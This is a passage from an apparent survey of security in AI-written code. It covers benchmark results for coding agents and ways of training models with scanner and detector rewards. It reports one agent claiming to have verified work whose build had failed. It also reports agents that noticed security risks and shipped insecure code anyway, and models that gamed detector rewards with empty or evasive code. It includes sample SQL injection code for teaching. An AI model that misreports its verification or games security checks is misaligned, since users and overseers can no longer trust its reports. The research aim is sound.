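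Kimi K3 read the specification and eleven other files, then wrote a 207-line class that parsed the uploaded text with the default method, `new Yaml().load(text)`. The usual build tool needed the internet, so the model compiled the project with libraries already stored on the machine. It wrote its own test program with 27 checks. While running them, it noticed that the import reported success when the archive was corrupt. It fixed this and extended the test to 33 checks, all of which passed.

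All 14 hidden functional tests also passed, but all four hidden security tests failed. Three used tags to create files on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an outside address. Kimi K3 had tested damaged input with some care but had never tried input designed to do harm.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed every test by using the same library's `SafeConstructor` option, which rejects these tags. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called a method that doesn't exist, so its program never compiled. When the build tool failed, the model attributed the failure to the missing network, reread its own file and reported that it had verified everything.

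Ordinary settings files contain no such tags, so functional tests can't tell the two parsers apart.

### Local checks and unstated policies

Wu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight families by what a programmer must do to prevent them. The table combines the results of all six models when run without the reminder.

| Family | Number of vulnerabilities | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
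|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization (turning stored text into objects, as in the YAML import) | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

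In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something on their behalf, such as a file that only the server can read. The last two families are small. The 2.4% is three successes in 126 attempts, and the 0.7% is one in 144.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that agents secure what a careful programmer would check anyway and miss rules that depend on how people will use the program. A memory-safety check usually belongs in the code the agent is writing. One task involved libheif, a library that reads images. Some images refer to other images, and a damaged file may have an empty list of references. Five of the six models checked for an empty list before reading from it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and its program crashed on the damaged files.

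The pattern has exceptions. Choosing the safe YAML parser is also a local decision, yet only 19.0% of attempts in that family succeeded. For code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code, 4.9% succeeded. Wu and colleagues also suggest that training agents to pass tests may have caused the gap, but they did not test this with a training experiment.

One objection to the results for the two weakest families is that an agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule nobody stated. This objection has some force for LocalAI, a program that lets users run AI models on their own computers. Users can install a model by giving its address, and an address that starts with `file://` refers to a file on the server's disk. The specification described how to find the file and read it. All six models tested wrote code that would read any file on the machine, and in the hidden tests that code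 returned the system's password file to whoever asked. The repaired version first checks that the file is inside the models folder.

Whether the check is necessary depends on who uses the program. Someone running LocalAI alone on a laptop may want to install a model from any folder, and the check would only get in the way. On a shared server without the check, every user can read the server's secrets. Viktorin made the same point about links in archives, which are harmless in a backup but dangerous in a download. An agent that sees only the function can't tell which case applies.

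The objection is weaker for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. Its settings include a password for a signing key, and it prints its settings in its reports, which people often publish. All six models wrote code that put the password in these reports. Claude Fable 5 ran the finished program, saw the password settings in the output and described this as intended. It is hard to imagine a user who wants to publish that password, and the field was named `password`. Still, the specification stated that this part of the settings appears in the reports, and the neighbouring code printed its fields the same way, so an agent could reasonably have read that as an instruction.

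For a trainer, whether any attempts succeed matters more than who is to blame for the failures. With eight programs per task and the joint pass rates in the table, about 97% of the groups of eight would contain a secure program for memory safety, but only about 5% would for information exposure.

### Asking for security

The reminder tests the objection more directly. Wu and colleagues added to every task a sentence asking for code that worked and was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The sentence didn't name any rule or explain who would use the program, so it shouldn't have helped if the agents had failed only because they lacked information.

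It helped three of the four models a great deal. Joint pass rates rose by 21.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.9 for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, while functional pass rates moved by no more than 2.5 points. So these models could have written many more of their programs securely from the original specifications but didn't. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint pass rate rose by only 1.1 points and its functional pass rate fell by 3.2, which suggests that it lacked the necessary knowledge or didn't use it.

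Even with the reminder, more than half of each model's programs failed at least one set of tests. The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialization. Scores on server-side request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest. The objection therefore seems right about these two families but wrong about much of the rest.

The gains are much larger than those in SusVibes, where naming the exact weakness added only 3.3 points. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the SusVibes agents already had a general reminder before they received the name. Claude 4 Sonnet is also more than a year older than the models in LSCBench and may have had less knowledge of how to prevent each weakness.

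### Risks that agents noticed

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, first posted in June 2026) shows that AI agents sometimes recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications that agents had written almost entirely, sampled 200 that were running on the public internet, and used AI tools to search them for vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers then checked the candidates and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the applications. They traced 658 of these to security rules that the user had never mentioned, such as checking on the server whether a visitor may see a page.

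Deng and colleagues then chose 70 of these vulnerabilities and restored each project to its state before the mistake. They asked an agent for the same feature again under eight different conditions, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. The same or a similar vulnerability came back in 434 of them. The agents' records showed that in 90 of those 434 runs, about one in five, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk and still delivered the insecure code. Often it left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. Kimi K3 did something similar in LSCBench when its own tests turned up a security problem and it decided that the test was too strict.

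The agents knew of the risk in at least 90 runs, and perhaps in more, since an agent may recognise a risk without writing it down. The records of the other 344 runs don't show whether the agent lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

The wording of the request made a large difference:

| Condition | Share of runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
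| Same request, asking for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same request, with a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Same request, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Longer request with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request, weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Short request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code implies that real people will use the program, which is part of what the LocalAI specification left out, though it doesn't state a security rule either. The request cut the rate of vulnerabilities caused by unstated rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. It didn't help when the user had asked for something insecure, although that group contained only four vulnerabilities.

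Detailed instructions had the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues saw in the records that agents followed them more literally and used less of their own judgment. The specifications in LSCBench are long and detailed, so agents may have scored lower than they would have with short requests. The specifications are most detailed for the smallest tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol did worst.

The results also varied between identical runs. In 123 of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and condition, the vulnerability returned in some of the three runs but not others. The researchers judged by hand whether it had returned.

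### Veracode's rising average

Models have recently done somewhat better on security tests that Veracode, a company that sells security scanning for code, has run since July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* (2025), the first report covered more than 100 models and 80 coding tasks, and 45% of the results contained a vulnerability. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, reported an average pass rate of 56%, almost the same as a year before. In October, Veracode (2026) reported that the average had risen to 62%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol led with 73%.

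The tests cover four types of weakness. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of cases and SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, in 84%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script ends up in a web page, in only 18% of cases, and log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a log file, in 13%. Veracode attributes most of the gain since July to cross-site scripting and reports no change in the other three.

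That explanation doesn't fit the figures well. If the four types counted equally, a rise from zero to 18% in one of them would add only 4.5 points to the average, which would be about 50% instead of 62%. Either the types have different weights or the figures cover different sets of models. Veracode also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so part of the rise may come from the choice of models. The announcement describes the 73% as a jump from a previous record of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini the previous November, on what it described as the standard set of 80 tasks. On that comparison, the best score has risen by one point in almost a year.

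The series also measures something narrower than LSCBench does. According to the July release, Veracode tests the models without an agent program and gives them no security instructions. It reports a security score and whether the code has valid syntax, but not whether the code does what the task required, so the 62% isn't a joint pass rate. Veracode also has a commercial interest in the result. Its October release recommends combining a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanning rather than relying on the best model alone.

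Both sets of results rank the five models they share in the same order, from best to worst: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Veracode's scores for them range from 70% to 58%, and LSCBench's joint pass rates from 24.7% to 16.4%. The two sets of results differ even more on individual weaknesses. Models avoided SQL injection in 84% of Veracode's cases, but in LSCBench only 24% of the working programs in that category were secure. For cross-site scripting, the models did better in LSCBench than in Veracode's tests, with 35% of the working programs secure. A model's score for a type of weakness depends heavily on the tasks chosen to represent it.

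## Scanners and learned detectors as rewards: REAL, SecureCodeRL and SecCoderX

LSCBench needed five security experts and several attack tests per flaw to judge programs for only 150 vulnerabilities. Rewarding a model for security during training requires scoring many thousands of programs, mostly for tasks that have no attack tests. A static analyser can check any program for the kinds of flaws it is designed to detect, without a test or an attacker. Several groups have therefore used an analyser's output as the security score in training, and one group trained a language model to detect flaws instead.

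### How a static analyser works

The simplest analysers match patterns. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, reports uses of `eval` (which runs a piece of text as code), weak encryption and risky ways of starting other programs. The `eval` rule does not check where the text came from.

Better analysers follow the data through the program. This function looks up a customer's hotel bookings, using an email address typed into a web page:

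```python
def bookings(cur, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return cur.execute(query).fetchall()
```

In SQL injection, an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address. The database then receives a condition that is true for every row and returns everyone's bookings.

To find it, the analyser needs three lists. One names the sources, where outside data enters the program. Another names the sinks, the calls in which outside data would be dangerous. The third names the sanitisers, which make such data harmless. The analyser marks `email` as untrusted. Since `query` contains `email`, it gets the same mark, and when `query` reaches the sink `execute`, the analyser reports a flaw. The usual repair sends the address separately:

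```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The database now treats the address only as a value to compare, the query text contains no outside input, and the analyser reports no problems.

This reasoning covers every possible address at once, so nobody has to think of the attack first. An analyser therefore seems ideal for checking a negative requirement, which also applies to every input.

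### Why no analyser is always right

Some programs will always defeat it. Consider this one, in which `simulate(p)` runs another program, p, in a sealed emulator and returns when p finishes:

```python
def handle(text):
    simulate(p)
    os.system(text)
```

The last line runs the user's text as a command, so if p finishes, an attacker can run anything on the computer. If p runs forever, the last line never executes and `handle` does no harm. An analyser that always judged `handle` correctly would therefore determine whether p finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do for every p.

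Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to yes-or-no questions about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. No analyser can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. (Real computers have finite memory, so checking every state is possible in principle, but it would take far too long.) Every analyser must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or leave some programs undecided.

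Ordinary code causes both kinds of error too. If `bookings` first checks that the address is on a fixed list of staff addresses, the function is safe, but an analyser that doesn't recognise the check will still report it. Replacing `cur.execute(query)` with `getattr(cur, "exec" + "ute")(query)` calls the same method, but a rule that looks for `execute` by name won't find it.

Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often an analyser will be wrong. It may rarely be wrong on short programs written in a plain style. A code model can also learn to write programs that are easy to analyse, so false alarms in training might only push the model towards a simpler style.

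### REAL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced REAL, a training method that relies on this kind of data tracing, in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They built their own detector because they found CodeQL ineffective on their tasks. The detector rewrites a program so that each assignment creates a new variable, which makes it clear where every value came from, and then searches for paths from sources to sinks that pass through no sanitiser. It takes the order of statements into account but analyses each function only once for all its callers. If one caller passes a fixed string to a helper function and another passes user input, the detector treats the helper's result as untrusted in both places.

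Yao and colleagues deliberately favoured catching flaws over avoiding false alarms. They report covering 18 types of weakness, including path traversal, but the list in their appendix omits CWE-22, the category for path traversal, so it is unclear whether the detector would catch the fault in `unpack`.

The reward combines the detector's verdict (1 if it finds nothing, 0 otherwise) with the share of functional tests passed, using the same form and equal weights as the reward of Le and colleagues. Code that doesn't run gets −1. The functional part was necessary because, in early experiments with the detector alone, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. The −1 penalty wouldn't apply to the empty version of `unpack`, which runs without error.

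The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that replaces the group average with a second network's estimate of the expected reward. The security tasks came from two sets. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks covering many weaknesses, and SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all about database queries. The table gives results for the largest model, as percentages of test tasks.

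| Training | SecCodePLT+: functional tests | Detector | Both | SafeSQL: functional tests | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30 | 39 | 11 | 65 | 88 | 59 |
| Imitating safe solutions | 87 | 51 | 46 | 81 | 89 | 73 |
| Reward from functional tests only | 78 | 35 | 29 | 87 | 6 | 4 |
| Reward from detector only | 34 | 84 | 29 | 64 | 100 | 64 |
| Reward from functional and security tests | 63 | 47 | 32 | 85 | 89 | 76 |
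| REAL | 76 | 83 | 62 | 86 | 100 | 86 |

REAL also beat four published methods for making code models more secure. At the smallest model size, however, imitating safe solutions did better on SecCodePLT+, scoring 46% to REAL's 40%.

The experiment in the third row also checks the LSCBench researchers' suspicion about training on tests. Rewarding the model only for passing functional tests raised its functional pass rate on SafeSQL from 65% to 87% and cut the pass rate on the detector from 88% to 6%. The smaller models' detector pass rates also fell below 10%. On SecCodePLT+, the drop for the largest model was only four points. Functional tests don't reward the safe form of a query over an unsafe one, but that alone doesn't explain why the model almost stopped using the safe form.

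The final scores are harder to interpret because the same detector provided the reward and did the final scoring. If the model had learned to write flaws in a form that the detector misses, its score would have gone up. The same problem affects the comparison with security tests, where tests look worse partly because the detector did the scoring. REAL also did better on functional tests, which don't depend on the detector, with 76% against 63% on SecCodePLT+. The perfect SafeSQL score means that the detector found no flaws in 85 programs. By the earlier 3/n rule, the model could still write a detectable flaw in up to about 3.5% of similar tasks, and that figure excludes flaws that the detector misses. The section on FALCON covers a later comparison that evaluated REAL with held-out tests.

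Yao and colleagues also followed one task through training. The smallest model at first pasted user input into a query whose logic was also wrong. It then switched to the safe form, and corrected the logic only later. The security reward levelled off earlier than the functional one. This makes sense for SafeSQL, where the same safe form solves the security half of every task but each query needs its own logic.

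### A scanner with nothing to find

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used Bandit to supply the security score. Their reward is

R = 0.6 R_func + 0.4 R_sec

where R_sec falls from 1 towards 0 as Bandit's findings get worse.

Sijwali and Saha were mainly concerned with the functional part. They used programming-contest problems, on which three open models passed all the tests for only 1.3% to 14.3% of tasks. Many of the failing programs were nearly correct. A common mistake was to compute the answer but never print it, and a reward based only on tests scores this as zero, the same as a syntax error. To distinguish such failures, they gave partial credit: 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed.

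They then tried four versions of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on 20 problems each. Bandit found no security issues in any program, so the security term was always 1.0. It added the same 0.4 to every reward and provided no training signal.

This is unsurprising given the tasks. Programs for contest problems read some numbers and print others. They involve no database, web page or uploaded files, so a security scanner has little to flag. Even in the larger benchmark, Bandit found nothing in 96.3% to 99.7% of programs before training. At 99.7%, only about 2% of groups of eight programs would contain one with a finding. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that the security term didn't distinguish their models.

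The functional results are also too small to support firm conclusions. The best version wrote valid syntax for 60% of problems, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem out of 20. Two other versions wrote valid syntax less often than the starting model. The reported average rewards are 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the best, so almost all of each average is the constant security term. Partial credit should have raised these averages, since a fair share of the programs parsed, so the table seems to use only the share of tests passed.

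The weights would matter more on tasks where solutions could trigger Bandit findings. A program that passes every test but has enough findings to bring its security score down to 0 gets 0.6. A program that runs, prints nothing and triggers no findings scores higher, at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, because it gets partial credit for failing harmlessly and a full security score.

### SecCoderX

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of security-relevant tasks by generating new ones from collections of real vulnerable code. In its method, SecCoderX, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests several kinds of software in which each piece of code might appear, then writes programming tasks likely to lead to the same weakness. This produced 24,000 tasks in five languages, covering 24 types of weakness.

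They also replaced the scanner with a learned detector. They argue that scanners cover too few weaknesses, take too long and often need code that compiles, while a training task may ask for a single function that doesn't compile on its own. They trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model, to reason through a program before judging it, first on example reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. During code training, the detector is also given the type of weakness that the task was designed to provoke, so it only has to check for that one.

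Across four test collections, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its alarms were correct. If half of the test programs were safe, it also flagged roughly 56% of the safe ones. Overall, the detector did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the same collections. Errors that vary at random from program to program partly cancel out over a long training run. Consistent errors don't, because vulnerable code written in a style the detector always misses earns the reward every time.

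The tasks have no functional tests, so SecCoderX needs another way to keep programs useful. It compares each new program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training. The reward is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

with these parts:

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer is correctly marked as code, and otherwise 0.
- r_vul is 2 if the detector finds the program secure, and otherwise 0.
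- r_len is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits.
- r_ast, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are. A syntax tree shows how a program's statements nest, and this comparison ignores the names of variables.

The last term of the formula gives a large bonus to code that is both secure and close to the original. Without the length term, empty code would always score well because it always counts as safe. The table applies the formula to `unpack`, with similarity values chosen for illustration.

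| Version of `unpack` | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, flaw detected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Original with a check on each path added | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Loop replaced by the library's own safe extraction | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| Empty program | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The formula works as intended in the second and fourth rows, but the third row shows a side effect. A programmer might well repair `unpack` by deleting the loop and calling `tar.extractall(folder, filter="data")`. That shortens the code from nine lines to four, so r_len is −2, and with a negative r_len any similarity to the original lowers the reward further. The repair scores below both the vulnerable original and the empty program. Wu, Du and colleagues chose these limits because most security fixes add code. Many do, but not those that replace code with a library call.

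SecCoderX avoided the large functional losses of two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder. The researchers measured an effective safety rate, which weights each secure program by how well it works. The table gives this rate averaged over two security benchmarks, and the share of tasks solved on the first attempt in HumanEval+, a general coding benchmark.

| Model | Measure | Before | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
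|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Effective safety rate | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Effective safety rate | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | HumanEval+ | 75.0% | 68.8% | 54.3% | 77.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Effective safety rate | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval+ | 26.0% | 26.0% | 34.9% | 28.3% |

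Wu, Du and colleagues describe the improvement in effective safety as about 10%, but that figure is relative, and the absolute gains are between 2 and 3.5 percentage points. These results come from the benchmarks' own security checks, whereas REAL's come from the same detector that gave the reward. On one of the benchmarks, though, another language model judged whether the programs worked.

The researchers also retrained the model with one part of the reward missing each time. Without the detector's verdict, the average share of programs that the benchmarks rated secure fell by six points, close to the original model's share. The similarity term was meant to protect functionality, and without it programs worked less often. However, the effective safety rate, which counts both functionality and security, rose by about half a point.

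### Rewards for single tokens

REAL, SecureCodeRL and SecCoderX each give one score to a whole program, although a vulnerability may depend on only a few characters. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of two C functions for copying text. `strcpy` copies until the text ends, even past the end of the space reserved for it, while `strncpy` stops at a given length. If the model picks `strcpy` in a program of several hundred tokens (the pieces of text it writes one at a time), a low score lowers the probability of all of them and doesn't show which one caused the vulnerability.

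Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make the signal more precise in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. In their method, SRCode, a second language model reads each finished program and marks the tokens that belong to secure parts, such as a length check. Each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the second model finds vulnerabilities, it also sets a penalty based on their number and severity. The method divides this penalty equally among all the tokens, so only the bonuses target specific tokens. Because the bonuses add up, a long or repeated check can earn more than a short one.

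Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B this way and tested it on C and C++ tasks with separate functional and security checks. The share of tasks passing both checks rose from 28.9% to 38.5%, compared with 30.8% for the same training without token rewards. These percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would mean the token rewards added about four successes. General coding scores stayed level or rose slightly. The method depends on the second model's knowledge of security, as the researchers acknowledge, so gaps in that knowledge carry over into the training.

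### How a program can satisfy a detector

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a system optimises hard for an imperfect score. Asking people to rate huge numbers of texts would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate its ratings, then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the large model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, a pattern called reward overoptimisation.

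When they optimised by generating n texts and keeping the proxy's favourite, the true score roughly followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected texts have moved from the original model's usual output, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the gain has fallen to zero. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed a higher peak.

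When a detector supplies the reward, the model is trained to write code in which the detector finds nothing, which is only a proxy for code that no attacker can break. A vulnerable program can still score well if its flaw takes a form that the detector misses, as with the call through `getattr`. Similarly, a function called `sanitize` that returns its input unchanged would get past an analyser that recognises sanitisers by name. A learned detector has no explicit rules to evade, but reassuring comments or variable names might influence it, which is why CIPHER's judge was instructed to ignore them. The model doesn't need to plan any of this, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including accidental evasions.

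A program can also score well on the proxy by doing less. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), which used Amazon's CodeGuru scanner in training, reports an extreme case in which the models learned that writing no code is always "secure". The researchers changed the reward so that an answer to a secure-coding task earned full marks only if it contained code and the scanner approved it. A refusal without code still earned 0.8, because models should refuse some malicious requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code. To discourage unnecessary refusals, they also trained on harmless security questions that the model had to answer.

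Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found less extreme cases in an audit of three earlier methods. None of the three uses a reward in reinforcement learning, but PromSec comes close. It asks a model for a program, scans it, repairs what the scanner found and rewrites the request, repeating until the scanner finds nothing or it reaches a limit. CodeQL found no flaws in 98.5% of PromSec's programs, yet 60% of them didn't work. When one task asked for a function that creates a private key, PromSec produced a script that creates a key and prints it, with no function for the rest of the program to call. The scanners and GPT-4o all passed another program that crashed as soon as it received a request.

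The audit also reworded the tasks, in one case turning instructions into a beginner's informal questions and in another reversing security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". Before any change, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the three methods' programs passed tests for both function and security. Afterwards, between 1.3% and 4.8% did. (The exact figures are uncertain, because the reported rate for programs that passed these tests and every analyser is higher than the rate for the tests alone, even though that standard is stricter.) The reversed advice is a harsh test, since a model that follows it is arguably following instructions. The beginner's questions are more worrying, because many people write that way. The low scores partly reflect the weakness of the underlying models, which date from 2023 or earlier.

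### The case for detectors

Researchers who train with detectors can answer some of these objections well. The collapse into empty programs happened in early experiments, and all the later designs include something to prevent it. REAL's models passed more functional tests than before, and SecCoderX's did at least as well on general coding.

Detectors can also be fast to run, and they cover many types of weakness. Scanners take a while to start, so Liu, Diwan and colleagues packed many programs into each request and analysed thousands of them in under a minute. This partly answers SecCoderX's argument that scanners are too slow for training. CodeGuru has 131 documented checks for Python, and PurpCode's examples of vulnerable code span 90 types of weakness. A security test covers only one task, and someone has to write it.

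It is less certain whether the measured gains would hold up under an independent check. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, then tested 66 of the methods, which aimed at readability, speed or security, on one model, Gemma 4 31B. It compared each method with using the same amount of computing to generate several programs and keep the one placed first by a ranking based partly on an analyser. Only one of the 66 clearly beat this baseline on its own main goal, about as many as chance would produce. The security methods reduced detector findings far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

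Kadam's result is a weaker argument against training for users who want a single answer. Compared with one attempt by the untrained model, 51 of the 66 methods improved on their main goal, though some gains were too small to rule out chance. Generating eight programs and ranking them multiplies the compute needed for every request, while training happens only once.

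## Known vulnerabilities as training tests: SecureVibe

A detector examines a program's text, so it can miss a flaw written in an unfamiliar form, and a model can earn the reward every time it writes one. The alternative is to run the program and attack it, which requires an attack for every training task. Known vulnerabilities already come with an attack that works on the old version of the program and fails on the repaired one. If that attack also works on a model's program, the program has a real flaw, whereas a detector can raise a false alarm.

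In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to write requested features. The agent earns the full reward only if its code passes both the functional tests and a set of security tests that it never sees.

### Real and constructed vulnerabilities

The training tasks came from two collections. One, PatchEval-Gen, has 200 tasks in JavaScript, Python and Go. Wang and colleagues made it from PatchEval, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. They followed the SusVibes method of removing a flawed feature and asking for it to be written again, and they left out every vulnerability that SusVibes also uses.

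In AutoBaxBench, as in BaxBench, the agent builds the server side of a web application from scratch. An automated system constructed the benchmark's 40 scenarios, and each comes in 14 versions for different programming frameworks, for a total of 560 tasks.

Together these make 760 tasks, which is few for training a large model. *AuraForge* (2026) addresses the shortage by automatically generating security tests for real projects and using them as training rewards.

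### Learning from examples first

Before designing the training, Wang and colleagues compared two agents on SusVibes, one using GPT-5.6 Sol and the other using Qwen 3.5 35B, the open model they later trained. Even when both agents produced working code, the Qwen agent was less than half as likely to plan and test for the security risk in the task.

Among 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, those where the agent had tested for the specific weakness that the benchmark checks were more often secure (a correlation of 0.20). For security tests of any kind, the correlation was −0.19. The negative correlation may arise because agents test more on harder tasks. Another caveat is that GPT-5.6 Sol itself labelled the testing behaviour. Still, the result fits the logic of negative requirements, since a test for one attack doesn't show whether the code resists another.

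The first stage of training was imitation. A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, attempted 240 of the tasks 20 times each, and the researchers kept its successes as examples. The examples covered four kinds of work:

- writing a feature from an ordinary request (505 examples)
- writing a feature after reading which weakness to avoid (938)
- writing a security test (110)
- naming the likely weakness types before starting (95)

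They kept a written test only if it ran and could tell the vulnerable version of the program from the secure one.

### The reward and the groups it keeps

The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt earns one of these rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
| A change that can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
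| Fails both sets of tests | −0.5 |
| Passes the functional tests only | 0.5 |
| Passes both sets | 1 |

According to the paper's appendix, any program that fails the functional tests gets −0.5, whatever its security result, so the empty version of `unpack` would get −0.5 even though it is harmless. A program that the grader can't score gets 0. An agent could therefore score higher by breaking the grader than by failing its tests.

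The trainer subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps a group only if the rewards differ and at least one is above zero. Because working but insecure code earns 0.5, a group with no secure program can still meet both conditions. The table shows what happens to three groups of eight attempts.

| Type of attempt | One secure, four insecure, three broken | Five insecure, three broken | Four secure, four insecure |
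|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | +1.46 | – | +1.00 |
| Works but is insecure | +0.56 | +0.77 | −1.00 |
| Fails the functional tests | −1.24 | −1.29 | – |

In the first two groups, training makes the insecure programs more likely, especially when no attempt was secure. It pushes the model away from insecure code only in the third group, where every program works. The partial credit keeps a struggling model learning, but in the second group the working programs it learns to write are insecure.

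### How often a group has nothing to teach about security

About 15% of the attempts on PatchEval-Gen earned the full reward during reinforcement learning, compared with about 30% on AutoBaxBench. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains no secure program is (1 − p)⁸. That gives

0.85⁸ ≈ 27% and 0.70⁸ ≈ 6%

so more than a quarter of the PatchEval-Gen groups would carry no information about how to pass the security tests. The paper's main text gives eight attempts per task, but its appendix gives four for this stage. With four, the figures rise to 52% and 24%.

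Some tasks are much harder than others, so attempts at the same task aren't independent, and more groups contain no success. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 15%, but 53% of the groups of eight contain no success. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on 15% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so 85% of the groups have no success, and the trainer discards the remaining 15% because their rewards are all equal.

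More attempts help only with tasks that the model can sometimes solve. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, a group of 19 has less than a 5% chance of containing no successes, but each attempt is a long session in which an agent reads, edits and runs a whole project.

Wang and colleagues report that the model had no successful attempts during this stage on one weakness type, CWE-434 (accepting uploads of dangerous files). But they also list CWE-434 among the types that never occur in the training tasks, so the model may never have attempted such a task. Either way, the model could not learn about that weakness directly from the reward.

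### Teaching itself with a hint

The researchers tried another method for tasks where success is rare. The model acts as both student and teacher. As the student, it writes a program from the ordinary request. As the teacher, it reads that program token by token, with a hint about the vulnerability added to its prompt.

For `unpack`, the hint might state that an archive entry named `../marker` must not create a file outside the uploads folder. Suppose the student has just written the line that joins the folder to the entry's name. Without the hint, the model might give a 5% probability to starting a check on the path next. With the hint, it might give 60%. Training moves the first figure towards the second. Over a whole program, the quantity to reduce is

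Σ D( p(· | request + hint, text so far), p(· | request, text so far) )

where the sum runs over every token, p is the model's distribution over the next token, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The trainer holds the teacher's side fixed and adjusts only the student's. In use, the model gets no hint, so it has to have learned the habit.

This gives a signal at every token of every attempt, including failed ones. According to the appendix, the researchers combined it with the test reward and dropped the filter's requirement that the rewards in a group differ.

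GPT-5.6 Sol was given the security tests and wrote hints at four levels of detail. The least detailed hints named only the type of weakness and barely helped, much like naming the weakness in SusVibes. The most detailed gave concrete attack inputs and the correct response to them. They worked much better, so SecureVibe used them. However, these hints also gave the teacher a rough description of the attacks in the tests, so a student could learn to defend against those particular inputs without learning the general rule.

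### What each stage added

The table shows the pass rates after each stage, averaged over three runs. The second and third rows show simpler versions of the imitation stage, for comparison.

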